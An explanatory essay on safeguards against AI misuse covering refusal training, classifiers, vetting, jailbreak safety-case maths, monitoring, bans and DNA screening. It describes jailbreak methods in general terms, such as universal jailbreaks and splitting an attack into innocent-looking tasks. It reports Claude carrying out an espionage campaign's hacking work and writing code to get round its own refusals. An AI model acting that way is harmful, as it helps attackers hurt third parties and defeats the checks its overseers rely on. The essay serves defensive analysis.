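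The main model learns to refuse through *refusal training*, in which the developer writes rules against helping with certain kinds of harm and trains the model to follow them. In one common method, people rate the model's answers, and further training makes highly rated answers more likely. If the raters prefer a refusal to a recipe for poison, the model learns to refuse. However, the model still has the knowledge needed to give the recipe, and a jailbreak can get the model to reveal it.

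Classifiers are separate from the model, so an input that gets the model to answer may still set off a classifier. The developer can also retrain a classifier without changing the model. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how Anthropic did this for its Fable 5 model. The company launched Fable 5 with a classifier that blocked almost all biology questions, because it judged that the model could give a weapons maker significant uplift. When the classifier fires, the system passes the request to Opus 5, a model weaker in biology. An innocent customer still gets an answer, and an attacker gets only as much help as Opus 5 will give. The classifier therefore works as an uplift limit for the requests it catches.

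In August 2026, Anthropic narrowed the classifier, which cut these diversions by about 85% in its tests. Questions about symptoms or laboratory results now mostly reach Fable 5, but virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5 because good and bad purposes are hard to separate in those fields. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from work on toxic components of snake venom. Attackers can exploit this by presenting a weapons project as ordinary research, so Anthropic also blocks some requests that are very probably harmless, as a safety margin. It checked that the narrower classifier still generally caught harmful and dual-use requests, but in its announcement it gave a figure only for the false alarms.

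An attacker who runs into a refusal or a classifier can rephrase the request and try again, so these safeguards mostly add effort and delay. They lower P, the chance that an attempt succeeds, because some attackers give up before they get what they need.

### Checking who is asking

Identity checks mainly reduce N, the number of attempts. Clymer and colleagues describe a set-up in which customers prove who they are through a service such as login.gov, the US government's sign-in system. Some people with harmful aims won't want their names attached to their requests, and those who try anyway will find it harder to come back after a ban.

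*Vetted access* reserves the most sensitive abilities for customers who pass a stricter check. Applicants to OpenAI's *Trusted access for biology research* must verify their identity, affiliation and authority to apply for their organisation, and must have a biology research purpose that fits the institution's mission. OpenAI also runs a *Life Science Research Special Access Program* for selected institutions that have service agreements with the company, and considers their biosafety and security controls before admitting them. The company acknowledges that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for researchers with beneficial aims. Anthropic has a similar programme for life scientists and also intends to offer trusted access to frontier biology abilities.

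Vetting lets a developer keep strict classifiers for the public without blocking approved virologists. But the people who pass are also the ones with laboratories and training, so a malicious insider at a vetted institute is much more likely to succeed than a typical stranger and may be able to do more harm. Vetting therefore greatly reduces the number of possible attackers but still admits some of the most dangerous ones, and the developer depends on the institute's own security to guard against them.

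### From evasion time to risk

If safeguards mostly slow attackers down, a developer needs to know whether the delay is long enough. Clymer and colleagues, including staff of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, worked out a way to answer this in an example *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. The developer in the example wants to show that its AI assistant, with safeguards, adds no more than a stated amount of expected harm a year.

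The argument is about novices, whom the paper defines as people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. An attempt counts only if a novice spends more than two weeks on it. The developer has to argue separately, from tests of the model's abilities, that the assistant could push risk above the limit only by helping novices along one known route. The argument about novices would not be enough for a model that also helps experts.

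The developer first measures an *evasion-cost curve*, which relates the time someone spends getting past the safeguards to the number of harmful requests they get answered. Experts write requests that a person following the route would need to make. Paid testers then try to get answers, in any order and with any wording. A grader scores each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 means the answer is as helpful as one from the model without safeguards.

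When the system would have banned a tester, the developer adds a time penalty instead, because testers who kept losing their accounts would have little time left to look for jailbreaks. A separate team estimates the penalty by trying to get around the identity checks, and experts adjust the estimate to account for methods that testers can't legally use.

The next piece is a *time-cost curve*, which relates the time a novice spends on an attempt to the chance that it succeeds. Experts estimate one version for a world without the assistant and another for an assistant without safeguards. Safeguards stretch the second version. Suppose an attacker would make Q requests a week if nothing stood in the way, so that r requests take r/Q weeks. If getting past the safeguards for those requests takes a further E(r) weeks, the attacker reaches the same point later:

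p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Here p_pre is the chance of success without safeguards and p_post is the chance with them.

Finally, the developer needs to know how long attackers will persist. Experts estimate this as a distribution, f(t), which the paper calls "willingness to pay", although the attackers pay in time. The risk in any scenario is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of attempts a year and D is the average harm of a success. This is the product N × P × h again, with the integral supplying P. The developer calculates R with the safeguarded assistant and subtracts R with no assistant, and the difference is the uplift in expected harm. (The paper's formula for the scenario with no assistant contains the curve for an assistant without safeguards, which appears to be a misprint, since the text defines a separate curve for that scenario.)

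The numbers in this example are invented. Novices attempt some attack ten times a year, and each success does $1 billion of harm. Without safeguards, an attacker completes ten requests in a working week. With safeguards, each request takes an extra working day, so ten requests take three weeks. An attacker then makes only as much progress in 12 weeks as they would have made in four without safeguards.

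| Time before the attacker gives up | Share of attackers | Chance of success, no AI | AI without safeguards | AI with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 60% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| 12 weeks | 30% | 0% | 4% | 1% |
| 36 weeks | 10% | 2% | 10% | 4% |
| Average | | 0.2% | 2.8% | 0.7% |
| Expected harm a year | | $20 million | $280 million | $70 million |

The attackers who quit after four weeks have no chance against the safeguards because they have made less than two weeks' real progress. Clymer and colleagues likewise assume nobody succeeds that quickly. The assistant adds $260 million a year in damage without safeguards and $50 million with them. If the developer's limit were $100 million, it could release only the safeguarded version.

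Delays work best against impatient attackers. The most persistent tenth of attackers cause $100 million of the $280 million in damage without safeguards, a bit over a third, but $40 million of the $70 million with them, more than half. A developer that misjudges how long a few determined people will keep trying could therefore be badly wrong about the remaining risk, and nobody has good data on how long they persist.

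If an access check in the same example keeps half of the attackers in each of the three rows off the model, the number of harmful uses halves. The expected harm that the assistant adds also halves, from $50 million to $25 million. Total expected harm falls by less than half, from $70 million to $45 million, because the people turned away can still attempt the attack without AI.

Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that such figures are uncertain and call their calculation a toy model. It assumes that attempts are independent, that a fixed number happen each year, and that AI affects risk only by saving attackers time. A developer can choose cautious values for everything, but the calculation may then raise so many alarms that people ignore them. The method's main benefit is probably that it relates a figure such as "seven hours to jailbreak" to how long attackers persist and how much time the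 model saves them. Without that context, the figure has no meaning for safety.

### What testers have measured

The best-documented classifiers are Anthropic's. Its paper *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that in automated tests, jailbreaks worked 86% of the time on an unguarded model and 4.4% of the time on one with classifiers. *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers*, also from Anthropic, reports that this first version raised computing costs by 23.7% and refusals of harmless requests by 0.38%. Outsiders whom the company paid to attack the system found one *universal jailbreak*, a method that works across many different requests.

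*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes the successor, which saves computing by working in two stages. Lightweight classifiers screen all traffic and pass only suspicious exchanges to classifiers that use more computing. Some of the lightweight ones are *linear probes*, simple classifiers that read the model's internal activity. The system refuses 0.05% of real traffic and uses a fortieth as much computing as a baseline classifier that checks whole exchanges. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, no attack got answers to all eight target questions in as much detail as an undefended model would give.

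Small differences in false refusal rates matter because so few requests are harmful. If one request in a million came from an attacker, a classifier that blocked every attack and 0.05% of harmless requests would block about 500 harmless requests for each harmful one. At a rate of 0.38%, it would block about 3,800.

Government testers have had more success. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* records universal jailbreaks in every system its team tested, though they are taking longer to find. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a British government announcement, reports that the time needed rose about 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, reports a rise from 10 minutes to seven hours over six months for some models. Jailbreaks for biological misuse took about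 five hours, while those for other harmful content took about 10 minutes. More capable models were not reliably harder to jailbreak, and Davies attributes the gains to developers' investment in safeguards.

The 2026 results are just as uneven. In May, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that the institute's testers had needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT. In July, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research group FAR.AI, compared the cost of reliably jailbreaking four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. FAR.AI's testers could not reliably jailbreak Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but they broke Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 for less than $300 each. Clymer and colleagues allow a novice a budget a hundred times larger than $300. OpenAI's refusal rate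 for Astra measures the share of test attacks that fail, not how hard it is to find one that works.

The hours and dollars needed for a first success can also mislead, because what matters is how much more time and money an attacker needs after that. In the invented example, every request took a working day. If one working day were instead enough to get a universal jailbreak, an attacker with 12 weeks would lose only that day, and their chance of success would rise from 1% back to almost 4%. Expert testers probably find jailbreaks faster than novices would, but a novice who can copy or buy one doesn't need the skill.

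A system can also resist universal jailbreaks and still give an attacker what they need. In the commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) objects that someone might be stuck on only one or two problems, which a single exchange could solve. Clymer and colleagues concede that their kind of safety case is hard to make when a few requests are enough to cause serious harm. The eight-question test suits a long project in which the attacker needs help at every stage, but it is less informative about a skilled person with one gap in their knowledge.

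### When one jailbreak works for everyone

None of these safeguards reduces h, the harm from a successful attack. In the invented example, each success costs $1 billion whether the attacker spent four weeks or 36. A developer that relies on refusals and classifiers alone has nothing in place to limit the damage from an attack that gets through.

Failures also tend to happen together, because someone who finds a universal jailbreak can post it for every attacker to use. In the example, expected harm would then rise from $70 million a year back towards $280 million, even though no attacker had become more skilled. The assumption that attempts are independent would no longer hold, and the number of attempts might not stay fixed either, since news of a working jailbreak could attract people who would not otherwise have tried.

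One jailbreak technique can affect a whole product even if no attacker uses it. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a jailbreak of Fable 5 prompted the US government to impose export controls. The models returned at the start of July, and Anthropic's new classifier blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. That is a good repair, but only for a known technique. Even if a classifier blocks 99% of tries, someone who makes 100 independent tries has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, so the developer also has to stop people from trying that many times.

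Developers reply that they use several layers of safeguards, pay outsiders to report jailbreaks, and fix weaknesses quickly. In the set-up Clymer and colleagues propose, the developer also buys jailbreaks on black markets if the price falls to what a novice might pay, and updates the model and classifiers every 24 hours.

Layers stop fewer attacks than multiplying their miss rates would suggest. If three layers each miss one attack in ten and their misses are independent, only one attack in 1,000 gets past all three. But if one attack in 100 gets past all three for a shared reason, such as a gap in the examples used to train them, at least ten times as many get through. Developers therefore need to test the layers together, as Clymer and colleagues do in their main evaluation.

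Rapid repair is the stronger part of the reply, because it forces the attacker to find a new jailbreak after each update. It also limits how long everyone is exposed. In the invented example, a public jailbreak adds up to $210 million a year, so a month's exposure adds very roughly $17.5 million.

Clymer and colleagues simulated a sudden failure of all safeguards to test the timing. Risk took three months to pass the developer's limit, because novices need a long time to complete an attack. A developer that promised to fix the problem or restrict access within one month would therefore act in time. The one-month figure is arbitrary, and the three months depend on the example's inputs. The simulation also assumes that the jailbreak does not bring in more attackers.

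This makes the reply fairly convincing for a biological project that takes a novice months and dozens of requests, but much weaker for a cyberattack that takes days. Clymer and colleagues leave fast attacks as an open problem. Repair also cannot take back an answer an attacker already has.

Bounties and in-house testing help only if they uncover weaknesses before attackers do. According to thezvi's reading of Anthropic's August 2026 report, the UK AI Security Institute is much better at finding new jailbreaks than the company's other sources. Anthropic says it has yet to reach its goal of in-house testing that outperforms its bounty participants. Because attackers can switch to a rival's model, the $300 results are a problem for more than the two companies concerned.

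### Eleven months without filters

Safeguards can also fail for many people at once without a jailbreak. Anthropic disclosed such a failure in August 2026 in its second Risk Report, a periodic assessment of catastrophic risks from its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's classifiers against biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors talk to its models and give feedback. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges.

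The cause was a software flag meant only for internal use. It switched off both the blocking and the logging, so reviewers had only the raw transcripts to examine. Outside vendors had screened the contractors, and many of these vendors could not have stopped even the less sophisticated attackers that Anthropic plans for. The company acknowledged that such an attacker could probably have got a job with one of its vendors. The classifiers, the logs and the vetting seem like separate safeguards, but all three were missing or weak in the same place.

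Anthropic then had its Claude Sonnet 5 model check everything users of these platforms had written. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and all but 62 of the remaining 440 came from safety testing. Staff read those 62 and a random 30 of the test transcripts. They found a handful of conversations with possible harmful uses but no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short. This is reassuring, although it depends on the model not having missed harmful conversations.

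Anthropic nevertheless corrected its February report, which had rated the risk as very low without considering the feedback platforms. It now says the risk in February was low. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) places this correction in the category of known chemical and biological weapons. It is separate from the report's better-publicised change, also from very low to low, in the risk of models acting against their developers' intentions.

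Anthropic had found no attack, so the correction reflects weaker confidence in the safeguards. The company said the discovery made other unknown gaps of the same kind more likely, and thezvi agrees that this is the right worry. Contractors had also exploited a flaw to get an access key, which let them use Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without biological classifiers for about two weeks. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip in April 2026 and contained it within 90 minutes.

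Clymer and colleagues' safety case depends on safeguards staying in place for as long as the model is available. This condition is easy to overlook, and both incidents bear on it. Clymer and colleagues argue that it will hold, citing the developer's commitments and the judgement that nobody outside the company is likely to be willing and able to remove the safeguards. At Anthropic, an internal setting removed them, so the testers' measurements of how long a jailbreak takes did not apply to users of the affected platforms. A developer that wants to rely on such measurements has to check regularly that the safeguards it tested are running on every route to the model, including those its contractors use.

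## Monitoring, account bans and withdrawal of access

*Monitoring* means looking for misuse across many exchanges, often after the model has answered, whereas a refusal or a classifier usually deals with one exchange at a time. A developer that finds misuse can ban the people involved, warn their victims or call the police. Like traceable output, monitoring belongs to both kinds of safeguard. It may make misuse less likely, because people fear getting caught, and it can limit the damage by cutting misuse short.

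Deterrence is the less certain of these effects. Suppose a fraudster expects to gain $10,000 and sees a 20% chance of a penalty equivalent to losing $40,000. The expected penalty is $8,000, so the fraud still looks worthwhile. At a 30% chance, the expected penalty is $12,000, which exceeds the gain. But if the only penalty is losing an account that costs $20 to replace, even certain detection will deter almost nobody. Deterrence therefore depends on whether the developer can identify the person and whether anyone outside the company will act on that information. It is also hard to measure, because there is no record of the people who decide not to try.

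### Harm that grows until someone stops it

Suppose harm builds up at a steady rate r until the developer detects and stops the misuse at time T. Expected harm is then r × E[T], where E[T] is the average time to detection, so halving that average halves the expected harm.

Fraud can cause harm at a steady rate r until the account is banned. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Chinese app studio that ran more than 20 dating apps on which Claude posed as real people. In two weeks of April 2026, these personas chatted with at least 25,000 people, or about 1,800 a day. If those people lost an average of $50 each (an invented figure), r would be about $90,000 a day. Losses would reach $2.7 million if the ban came after 30 days and $1.35 million if it came after 15, provided that the studio kept finding new victims at the same pace.

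A few slow detections can dominate the average detection time. If a developer catches nine campaigns after two days each and a tenth after 100 days, the average is 11.8 days. Catching each of the nine in one day would lower the average only to 10.9 days, while catching the tenth in 50 days would lower it to 6.8.

Faster detection also helps less when the attacker finishes quickly. Suppose reviewers have a 5% chance each day of catching a campaign, so that catching it takes 20 days on average, and the developer doubles that chance to 10%. This halves the harm from a campaign that would otherwise never end. If the campaign would end by itself after five days, its average duration falls only from about 4.5 days to 4.1, which prevents about 9% of the harm. Some real intrusions are faster. Anthropic reports that one breach of a software company took only hours from first access to bulk data theft,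 and that another intruder attacked roughly 30 AI companies in about four days. A daily review would be too late to protect the software company but could still protect many of the AI companies.

The formula does not apply when a single answer gives an attacker everything they need for an attack. If that attack does $1 billion of harm, the harm is the same whether the developer notices in an hour or a week, because a ban only prevents further questions. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic assumed that non-experts would need dozens of queries over weeks or months to make a biological weapon. It conceded that someone might instead get a detailed plan in one session and carry it out alone, in which case it would have less confidence in its safeguards.

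Even after a model has given an attacker a useful answer, a long gap before the attack gives the police time to act. Suppose the attack comes six months after the answer and the police need two months to find and stop the attacker, so a report must reach them within the first four months. Cutting detection time from five months to three could then prevent the whole attack, but cutting it from two months to one would make no difference. If there is a 50% chance that the report arrives in time and a 60% chance that the police then succeed, expected harm falls by 30%, from $1 billion to $700 million, with almost none of that reduction due to the account ban.

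### From a warning sign to a ban

Some review happens in real time, when a company can block an answer with a classifier or change it. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude*, the system can add instructions that steer the model's response if a user seems to be trying to produce spam or malware.

Delayed review can use slower and more powerful classifiers, because no customer is waiting. In May 2025, Anthropic planned to use such classifiers to find jailbreaks for biological weapons. By February 2026, it had given this less priority because the results were not "actionable enough". According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, its investigators still look into past activity, using leads from automated tools, enforcement staff, outside partners and public sources. For example, a tip from a group that tracks the Russian mercenary company Wagner led them to an account producing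 propaganda for the Central African Republic.

Investigators then try to link accounts, because banning one account achieves little if the same person has many others. One person in Bangladesh rotated through 29 accounts to produce fake news. In another case, shared hosting let investigators connect about 70 seemingly independent news sites to a single account. Anthropic can also require users who appear suspicious to verify their identity, and it bans those who fail.

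Attackers can get round these safeguards by stealing a legitimate customer's API key, the code that lets the customer's software use a model. The thief's requests then look like the customer's own. Anthropic describes criminals who used one stolen key for roughly three weeks and an activist hacker who ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys.

After a ban, the AI developer may share what it learned with authorities and other developers, and warn the victims. A ban does not undo a theft, but a company that has been warned can change its passwords and remove the intruder's hidden access, which the developer cannot do for it.

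A case in Canada shows how much can depend on whether a company reports a banned user to the police. In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT account, and staff reviewed it and banned the user. About a dozen employees had debated what to do, according to The Standard. In a letter to a Canadian minister, OpenAI said it had not reported the user because it had seen no "credible and imminent planning". On February 10, 2026, the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. paNOW's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026) reports that the user had a second account, which the company found only after police had named the attacker. Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026) confirms that OpenAI contacted the police only after the attack.

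The police would have had eight months to act, though nobody can know whether they would have prevented the killings. A rule that requires an attack to be imminent excludes the cases in which the police have the most time. OpenAI has since changed its rules and says it would have sent this user's messages to the police under the new ones, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *OpenAI says recent policy changes would have flagged Tumbler Ridge shooter’s messages* (2026).

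### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using its programming tool, Claude Code, to break into other organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The roughly 30 targets included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Investigators confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

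The operators persuaded Claude to take part by claiming to work for cybersecurity firms that were testing defences. Their software split each attack into small tasks that each looked legitimate on their own, and Claude did an estimated 80–90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and sorting a victim's data, while a person spent five to 20 minutes reviewing the results. Claude also made mistakes that slowed the operators down, such as reporting passwords that didn't work.

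Splitting up the tasks defeated checks on single requests, but the attack as a whole was easier to notice. The campaign sent several requests a second at its peak, and Anthropic says this sustained activity eventually led it to detect the attack. Over the next ten days, the company banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and worked with authorities.

Anthropic does not give the campaign's start date, so the time to first detection is unknown. T also includes the ten days of investigation, because harm can continue until the last account closes. It can continue after that too, since the operators seem to have handed their access to other teams. It is also unclear how much harm the bans prevented. Most of the 30 targets had no confirmed intrusion, but some of them may have been protected by their own defences.

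### Five biology cases

Anthropic's September 2026 report describes five cases in which scientists used the company's models for research that could support biological weapons. The report withholds the scientists' names and countries. It does not claim that any of them meant harm, so none of the five is an established case of misuse.

| Research | What Anthropic saw | What it stopped | What remained uncertain |
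|---|---|---|---|
| Chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus | A grant application for making the virus spread more easily and evade immunity | A classifier blocked the requests, and bans followed | The work could help vaccine makers, but the site was a military institute |
| Bird flu | Weeks of planning, in thousands of messages, for experiments on adaptation to mammals | Classifiers kept the researcher on Anthropic's weakest models until the ban | The work could help detect a natural pandemic strain or create one |
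| Orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox | A complete grant application that Opus 5 drafted in about an hour | No block, and a ban afterwards | The plan was to weaken a virus, but the findings could also help strengthen one |
| Venoms | A catalogue of venom toxins and a system for optimising them | Little before a ban in May 2026 | The stated goal was new medicines, but the system could also design paralysing agents |
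| Toxins | Redesigned toxins for a national programme | Little before a ban in May 2026 | The aims seemed largely medical, but the researcher asked Claude to keep progress reports vague |

The chikungunya case shows how briefly a ban can keep an operator out. After the classifier blocked the requests, investigators looked further and found a platform that served dozens of life scientists in regions where Anthropic does not offer its models. The platform disguised its users' location and used a service that kept no records of their chats. In May 2026, Anthropic banned the accounts, helped take down the relay networks, and informed authorities and other AI companies. The operator returned within days. Within weeks, the operator was developing the platform on ordinary subscriptions under new identities, and had set it up so that questions Claude would refuse went to a more permissive model.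 Claude wrote much of the code for this and also helped edit later papers from the chikungunya project.

An operator who loses five days to each ban and then works for 30 days before the next one is still active six-sevenths of the time. Bans can achieve more if the operator loses money, contacts or access to the strongest model with each return. In the bird flu case, for instance, the researcher had only weak models, and Anthropic judged that these gave mainly clerical help.

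The classifier did not block most of the work on the two toxin projects because Anthropic designed it to keep novices away from known weapons, and these users were experts working on new compounds. Anthropic concludes that a classifier cannot reliably identify a user's intent in such work, so the company should offer its most advanced biology abilities only to vetted users. The problem extends beyond five cases. A review of 30 days of activity linked to adversarial state institutions found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some could also have had harmful uses.

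Nuclear Threat Initiative's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter* calls it encouraging that Anthropic detected and disrupted the activity, and advises readers neither to dismiss the findings nor to overreact. The advice is sound, but "disrupted" covers a wide range of results. The chikungunya platform soon returned, and the orthopoxvirus researcher already had a finished application before the ban.

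### Withdrawing a model from everyone

A developer can also shut off a hosted model for all users at once. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Three days later, after learning of the Fable 5 jailbreak, the US government ordered the company to cut off foreign nationals. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. On June 26, the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

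Clymer and colleagues' example safety case relies on a promise to fix a broken safeguard or restrict access within a month. The suspension shows that a company can cut off access much faster, though in this case it acted on a government order. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers can't cut off access to open weights.

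This withdrawal probably prevented little harm. In Anthropic's tests, several weaker models found the same software flaws that the jailbroken Fable 5 had found, and every model tested could write the one demonstration attack. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (2026) also argues that the restriction was hard to sustain while similar abilities were available elsewhere. If attackers can switch to a model that is 90% as useful to them, a withdrawal lowers r by only about 10%, while legitimate customers lose the whole service. Withdrawing a model with no close substitute could be well worth the disruption.

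The government had not said in advance what would justify a withdrawal. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision arbitrary because it followed no formal testing process or agreed threshold. Four months later, the administration still had not published its framework for AI models. Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* that it remained unclear which models the framework covered. Without a published rule, developers cannot plan for a withdrawal, and customers cannot tell how much to rely on a model.

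### Privacy and self-reporting

Monitoring reduces users' privacy, because a company has to keep private conversations and sometimes read them. Anthropic's investigations show how much a company can see. Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, had secretly passed its customers' requests to Claude, and Anthropic found that these included working passwords and surveillance footage that a user had collected to track one person. The customers had no way of knowing that a second company held their data.

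Developers can reduce the loss of privacy by having software search for narrow categories of misuse and letting staff read only what it flags. Anthropic argues that it needs at least basic records to identify misuse, and the chikungunya platform's use of a service that kept no records supports this argument. This is a reason to keep records of dangerous biology, but it does not justify keeping every customer's conversations indefinitely.

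Reports to the police are more intrusive. *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, by the plaintiffs' law firm Edelson, relays OpenAI's concern that too many reports could distress young people if officers arrived unannounced. If one flagged user in 1,000 would go on to attack someone, reporting every flagged user would send the police to 999 other people for each attacker. A threshold based on how specific and serious a plan is, rather than how soon the attack would come, could reduce that number without excluding attacks that are months away.

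Another objection is that outsiders mostly learn about the cases that companies find and choose to publish. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, but these were only some of the accounts it banned. Even a full count would not measure how much misuse the company missed, and a rising count could mean either more misuse or better detection. Formal reporting rules may not solve this problem. Anthropic's compliance framework defines a "critical safety incident" to include stolen weights and catastrophic harm that has occurred, but does not list misuse that the company stopped in time. thezvi notes that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review of the August 2026 Risk Report but did not. In the Tumbler Ridge case, The Wall Street Journal first reported the story.

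The companies do publish embarrassing details. Anthropic, for example, disclosed that a banned operator had returned within days and that Claude had written code to get round its own refusals. Such disclosures make the published cases more believable, but they give no information about the cases the companies never found. Outside testers could measure missed misuse more directly by running harmless mock campaigns and recording how long each lasted before a ban.

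Comparing independent sources would also help estimate the total number of campaigns. Suppose a company's tools detect 80 campaigns in a year, outside researchers find 20, and 10 appear on both lists. The tools detected half of the researchers' cases, so if they detect half of all campaigns, the total is about 160. The true total is probably higher, because a well-hidden campaign is likely to escape both the company and the researchers.

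## Defences outside the AI model

Developers cannot ban people who run a model on their own computers, and they miss some of the people who misuse their services. In both cases, other people have to supply the safeguards. Companies that make DNA can refuse suspicious orders, programmers can fix software flaws, and hospitals can treat the sick.

For these defences, it is more useful to treat the attack itself as the top event, when someone releases a pathogen or gets into a computer system. If the top event were harmful use of the model, all of these measures would count as limiting damage, and a software update would be in the same class as a vaccine. *Deterrence by Resilience* (2026), a report from Harvard's Belfer Center, divides biological defences in a similar way, putting DNA screening under prevention and treating detection, response and resilience separately.

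| Measure | How it helps | Effect if the attack is the top event |
|---|---|---|
| DNA screening | Keeps an attacker from buying genetic material | Makes it less likely |
| Software patching | Removes the flaw an intruder would use | Makes it less likely |
| Outbreak detection | Starts the response while few people are ill | Limits damage |
| Protective equipment and vaccines | Reduce infections and deaths | Limit damage |
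| Network segmentation | Confines an intruder to one part of a network | Limits damage |
| Backups | Let a victim restore lost data | Limit damage |

### Screening DNA orders

Someone with a design for a virus still needs its genetic material, and one way to get it is to order synthetic DNA. The supplier's software compares each order with a list of dangerous sequences. If it finds a match, staff can ask what the DNA is for and refuse the order. This check happens before the supplier ships anything, so it doesn't have to be faster than an attack already under way.

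Screening against a list of known sequences can miss a rewritten one, because two different sequences can do the same biological job. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) describes a test in which researchers used open-source protein-design software to produce rewritten sequences. Existing screening tools did not reliably catch them, and the researchers patched the gap afterwards. The patch shows that screening can improve, but attackers may find variants that the researchers did not try.

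CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* argues that fixed lists of known threats will not be enough once novel organisms are relatively easy to design. Such lists are a poor defence against organisms that have never existed. CSIS, a Washington think tank, thought that making design this easy was considerably beyond the best AI systems of the time but possibly closer than it seemed. According to *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026), a Stanford team reported in August 2026 that it had used AI to design a synthetic virus. That one result doesn't mean novel organisms are now easy to design.

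Attackers can also look for a supplier that does not screen. The Belfer Center notes that DNA screening is not mandatory across the whole private market in the United States. Suppose 19 of 20 suppliers each catch 95% of dangerous orders and the last doesn't check. An attacker who picks a supplier at random gets the DNA about 10% of the time, while one who knows which supplier doesn't check gets it every time. Better screening by the other 19 would not stop the second attacker. A law that made the last supplier screen to the same standard as the others would cut that attacker's chance on a single order to 5%.

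Tests of DNA screening software measure how many dangerous sequences it catches. The number of attacks it prevents also depends on who would have placed an order and whether they could have used the DNA, so estimates of the overall effect rest on forecasters' judgement.

Screening is also much better at stopping some attackers than others. An August 2026 RAND report led by Steph Guerra sorts would-be attackers into six types, from individuals or small groups with few resources to states nearly as advanced as the US. According to ScholarPeer, RAND's analysts think that cutting off information and materials may stop a lone attacker but will mostly fail against a state, which has to be deterred instead. Ideologically driven groups are fairly easy to disrupt but hard to deter.

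RAND's *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026) proposes nine overlapping defences to control access to information, disrupt access to materials, look for signs of misuse, and deter attackers. It considers only events about ten times the scale of COVID-19 or worse, and concentrates on preventing a release. If the attack is treated as the top event, the plan therefore mainly aims to reduce its likelihood.

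One of RAND's ideas is to pool warning signs from AI companies, DNA suppliers and government agencies. Suppose one innocent customer in 100 asks an AI model something suspicious, and one in 100 places a suspicious DNA order. Among 100,000 innocent customers, each sign alone would flag 1,000 people. If the two signs were independent, only about ten people would show both, few enough to investigate properly. The real number would be higher, because a virologist may well do both for the same legitimate reason.

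### Catching an outbreak early

After the release of a pathogen, a fast response does the most good while the outbreak is small. If infections start with one person and double every four days, about 1,000 people are infected after 40 days, but only about 130 after 28. A health service that notices the outbreak on day 28 rather than day 40 therefore has about an eighth as many people to find and isolate. Early detection helps most with diseases that spread quickly. If infections doubled every 12 days, noticing the outbreak 12 days sooner would only halve the number.

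The Belfer Center calls American outbreak detection too reactive and examines what went wrong with existing monitoring during the COVID-19 pandemic. Natural epidemics are a reasonable guide to how monitoring performs, but an attacker might release a pathogen in several cities at once or choose one that doctors would not recognise.

Protective equipment can help before anyone has identified the pathogen, if stockpiles are large enough. Vaccines usually have to match the pathogen, so developers can't finish one for a virus that nobody has seen. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, lists ways to shorten the resulting delay. Governments could pay for medicines that work against many pathogens, such as broad-spectrum antivirals, and for factories that can quickly expand production. Toner, who isn't a biosecurity expert, offers these as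 a sketch.

None of these measures sets an upper limit on deaths. Masks and vaccines reduce the harm by a proportion, and they reduce it less if people refuse them or supplies run out. Early detection can do more, because a response that ends an outbreak in its first weeks prevents a pandemic, which is the worst outcome.

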